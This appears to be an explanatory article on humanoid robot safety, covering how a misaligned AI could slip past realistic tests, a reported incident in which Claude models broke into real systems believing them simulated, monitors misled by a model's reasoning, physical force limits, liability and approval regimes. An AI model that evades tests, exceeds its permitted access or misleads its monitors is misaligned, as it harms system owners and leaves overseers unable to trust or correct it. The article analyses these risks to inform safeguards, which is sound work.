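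Realistic tests help only if the AI sometimes mistakes them for real work. An AI that mistakes one test in 100 for real work, and misbehaves whenever it makes that mistake, has about a 2 per cent chance of getting through 400 test crossings without being caught. If it misbehaves in only one in 1,000 of the situations it believes are real, that chance rises to 99.6 per cent.

Gradual deployment has the same weakness. An AI that waited to cause harm until it controlled thousands of robots would pass the checks at every earlier stage, and its safety record would be the reason for giving it more robots. Nobody has observed a robot doing this.

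The closest evidence comes from software agents. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, then used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database.

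The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. When the researchers replayed the incident with stronger signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Here the model dismissed signs that its surroundings were real and acted as if nothing was at stake. This differs from behaving well because someone is watching, but in both cases behaviour in tests no longer predicts later behaviour. Anthropic says that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment this severe, and that future models may recognise evaluations and behave better during them.

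The company then built a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82 per cent of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31 and 33 per cent, and only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. The rates are a poor guide to what the models would do in the real world, because the two newer models were right about the simulation and the automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

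One of Anthropic's suggested explanations is that the models' many simulated training exercises may have biased them towards assuming a simulation whenever they are unsure. This should worry robot makers, because developers also train much of a robot's software in simulators and test it with padded dummies. An AI trained this way could conceivably treat a crouching worker as another dummy, though no study here shows a robot doing so.

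The incidents are weaker evidence for the worst scenarios, because the investigation found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between models and no attempt to evade oversight. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a company it knew was real, but it stopped doing so in replays that included an operator's note that the attack was not authorised. A clear boundary can therefore work, at least for some models.

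A monitor that reads an AI's reasoning can repeat the AI's mistakes. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions during the incident, because it relied on the claims in the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. With that reasoning removed, it flagged about half. A scanner that only measures the distance to a person cannot be misled in this way.

### Do physical limits hold whatever the AI intends?

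Physical limits are the strongest safeguard against both hijacking and misalignment, because a robot can't exceed them, whoever or whatever commands it. How well they work depends on where the maker puts them.

| Where the limit is | What someone who controls the main computer can do |
|---|---|
| A setting in the main software | Change it |
| A separate safety controller | Change it only by breaking into that controller too |
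| The size of the motors and gears | Nothing, without rebuilding the robot |

Laflamme's attack on the G1 gained control of the computer that runs the robot's movement. In the Siemens experiments with a G1, the emergency stop relied on software on the robot's own computer to halt it. An attacker with full control could presumably make the robot ignore that stop. A capable robot therefore needs a power switch that no software can override. Cutting the power may make the robot fall, but that is usually better than leaving it under an attacker's control.

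The reply is largely convincing for a weak or slow robot. A hijacked robot vacuum cleaner can film a home but can't crush anyone. A 30-kilogram robot whose gearing limits it to 0.5 metres per second has less than 4 joules of kinetic energy.

A robot's force is harder to limit when its job requires strength. Agility's Digit 5 can carry 23 kilograms, and just holding up that load takes about 226 newtons. The limit for sustained pressure on an adult's chest is 140 newtons. Motors that can do the job can therefore exceed the limit, and only software or a safety controller can stop them. A 10-kilogram box needs about 98 newtons, so a weaker robot could carry it and come much closer to staying within the limit, which is a good reason to buy a robot for the loads it will actually carry.

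Motor limits don't reduce the danger of a heavy robot falling, which is the same whether the robot trips or its software makes it fall. They also don't prevent harmful actions that take little force, such as turning on a gas hob. A safety filter that keeps the robot away from people would still let it turn on the hob in an empty kitchen.

Limits on individual robots also don't limit what a fleet can do together. Ten robots that can each push with 140 newtons could together hold a door shut with 1,400 newtons, roughly the weight of a 140-kilogram object. In RAND's port scenario, vehicles block the roads, which doesn't require them to be fast or strong or to hit anyone.

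A fleet needs limits on coordination as well. Each site could have its own way to cut the power, and robots could reject any command addressed to several sites at once. RAND also suggests an authorised human "overwatch" that could redirect malfunctioning or hijacked robots by encrypted radio. This system could save lives in an attack, but anyone who broke into it would control every robot it covered. A central system that can only stop robots would be a less dangerous target than one that can also steer them.

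### Makers who skip the measures

These measures all depend on a maker who tries to build a safe robot. Kolhar notes that anyone can buy a humanoid for $14,000 even if nobody has reviewed a safety certificate or verified a standard test for it. Many of the relevant standards are voluntary or still in draft, so selling such a robot may be legal. Kolhar's employer could benefit from stricter expectations for cheap rivals, but the concern is fair.

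Liability could make careless makers pay, but nobody knows how courts would apply it. If an AI-controlled robot injures someone, the person who gave the command, the robot's manufacturer and the company that trained the AI could each blame the others. According to Barez, courts have not yet applied existing product and consumer laws to these situations. Barez also expects companies to feel pressure to release robots quickly until regulators settle who is responsible.

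A maker that is unsure whether it will have to pay for injuries may leave out a safeguard that would prevent them. Suppose a safety controller costs $500 per robot and prevents one injury a year in every 1,000 robots, with damages of $1 million per injury. Over one year it saves $1,000 in damages per robot, so a maker that always had to pay would fit it. If the maker expects to pay in only three cases out of ten, the saving falls to $300 and leaving the controller out looks cheaper.

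Clear liability would correct this for ordinary injuries. It works less well for catastrophes, because a company with $50 million can't pay $1 billion in damages, so it has no more financial reason to prevent a $1 billion disaster than a $50 million one. Compulsory insurance would help, since an insurer would want evidence of safety before covering the damages the company couldn't pay, but insurers also limit how much they will pay.

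Even a company that studies AI safety can give up a precaution to make its product more attractive. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that rewarded it for stopping at a legitimate obstacle and one without. Employees found the version without the exercises much more usable, and the company chose it. There was little evidence at the time that the exercises helped, but the company now considers removing them a mistake.

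### Mandatory approval or the market

The main argument for mandatory approval is that many of the people at risk can't check a robot's safety. A family, unlike a warehouse operator, can't demand test results and send an engineer to verify them. Approval also protects careful makers from being undercut by those who save money on safety. Vermeer and colleagues point to aviation, where dedicated public bodies helped build trust in flying. They call the comparison imperfect but argue for setting up similar institutions before designs and habits become hard to change.

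The argument for leaving testing to the market is that so little is known about how to test these robots that a regulator that fixed its tests now might require the wrong ones. Large companies could also handle the paperwork more easily than small ones. If robots would take over work that injures people, delaying them would mean more injuries. Customers, insurers and bad publicity already put pressure on makers, and Kolhar sees the gap in testing as a problem of engineering culture that regulation alone can't solve.

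Market pressure is strongest in industry, where a few large customers buy many robots. It is weakest for cheap robots sold to the public, whose buyers mostly see the price and promotional videos. It also does little to prevent attacks on a whole fleet, because most of the victims may never have bought a robot.

Robots that change after sale are hard to approve with a single certificate. *ARC* proposes replacing it with permission for one robot to do one type of task at one site. A minor injury or near miss would automatically suspend the permission, and a serious injury would end it. This suits robots whose software changes, but it gives staff a reason not to report near misses, so someone outside the site would need access to the robot's recordings. The company behind the proposal would also benefit if regulators adopted it.

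It would be sensible to regulate a robot according to how much harm it could do if its software made it attack people. Ordinary product law, with clearer liability rules, is probably enough for a light robot with weak motors and no useful hands. A robot that is strong enough to cause serious injury, or that belongs to a fleet that can be controlled from a single account, should need approval from an independent body before sale.

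Approval bodies cannot yet test reliably for an AI's hidden goals, but they can check whether the force limits still hold after a takeover of the main computer, whether the power switch works without software, and how many robots someone could control with a stolen credential. Makers should have to repeat those checks whenever an update affects them, and tell buyers how long they will keep fixing security flaws.
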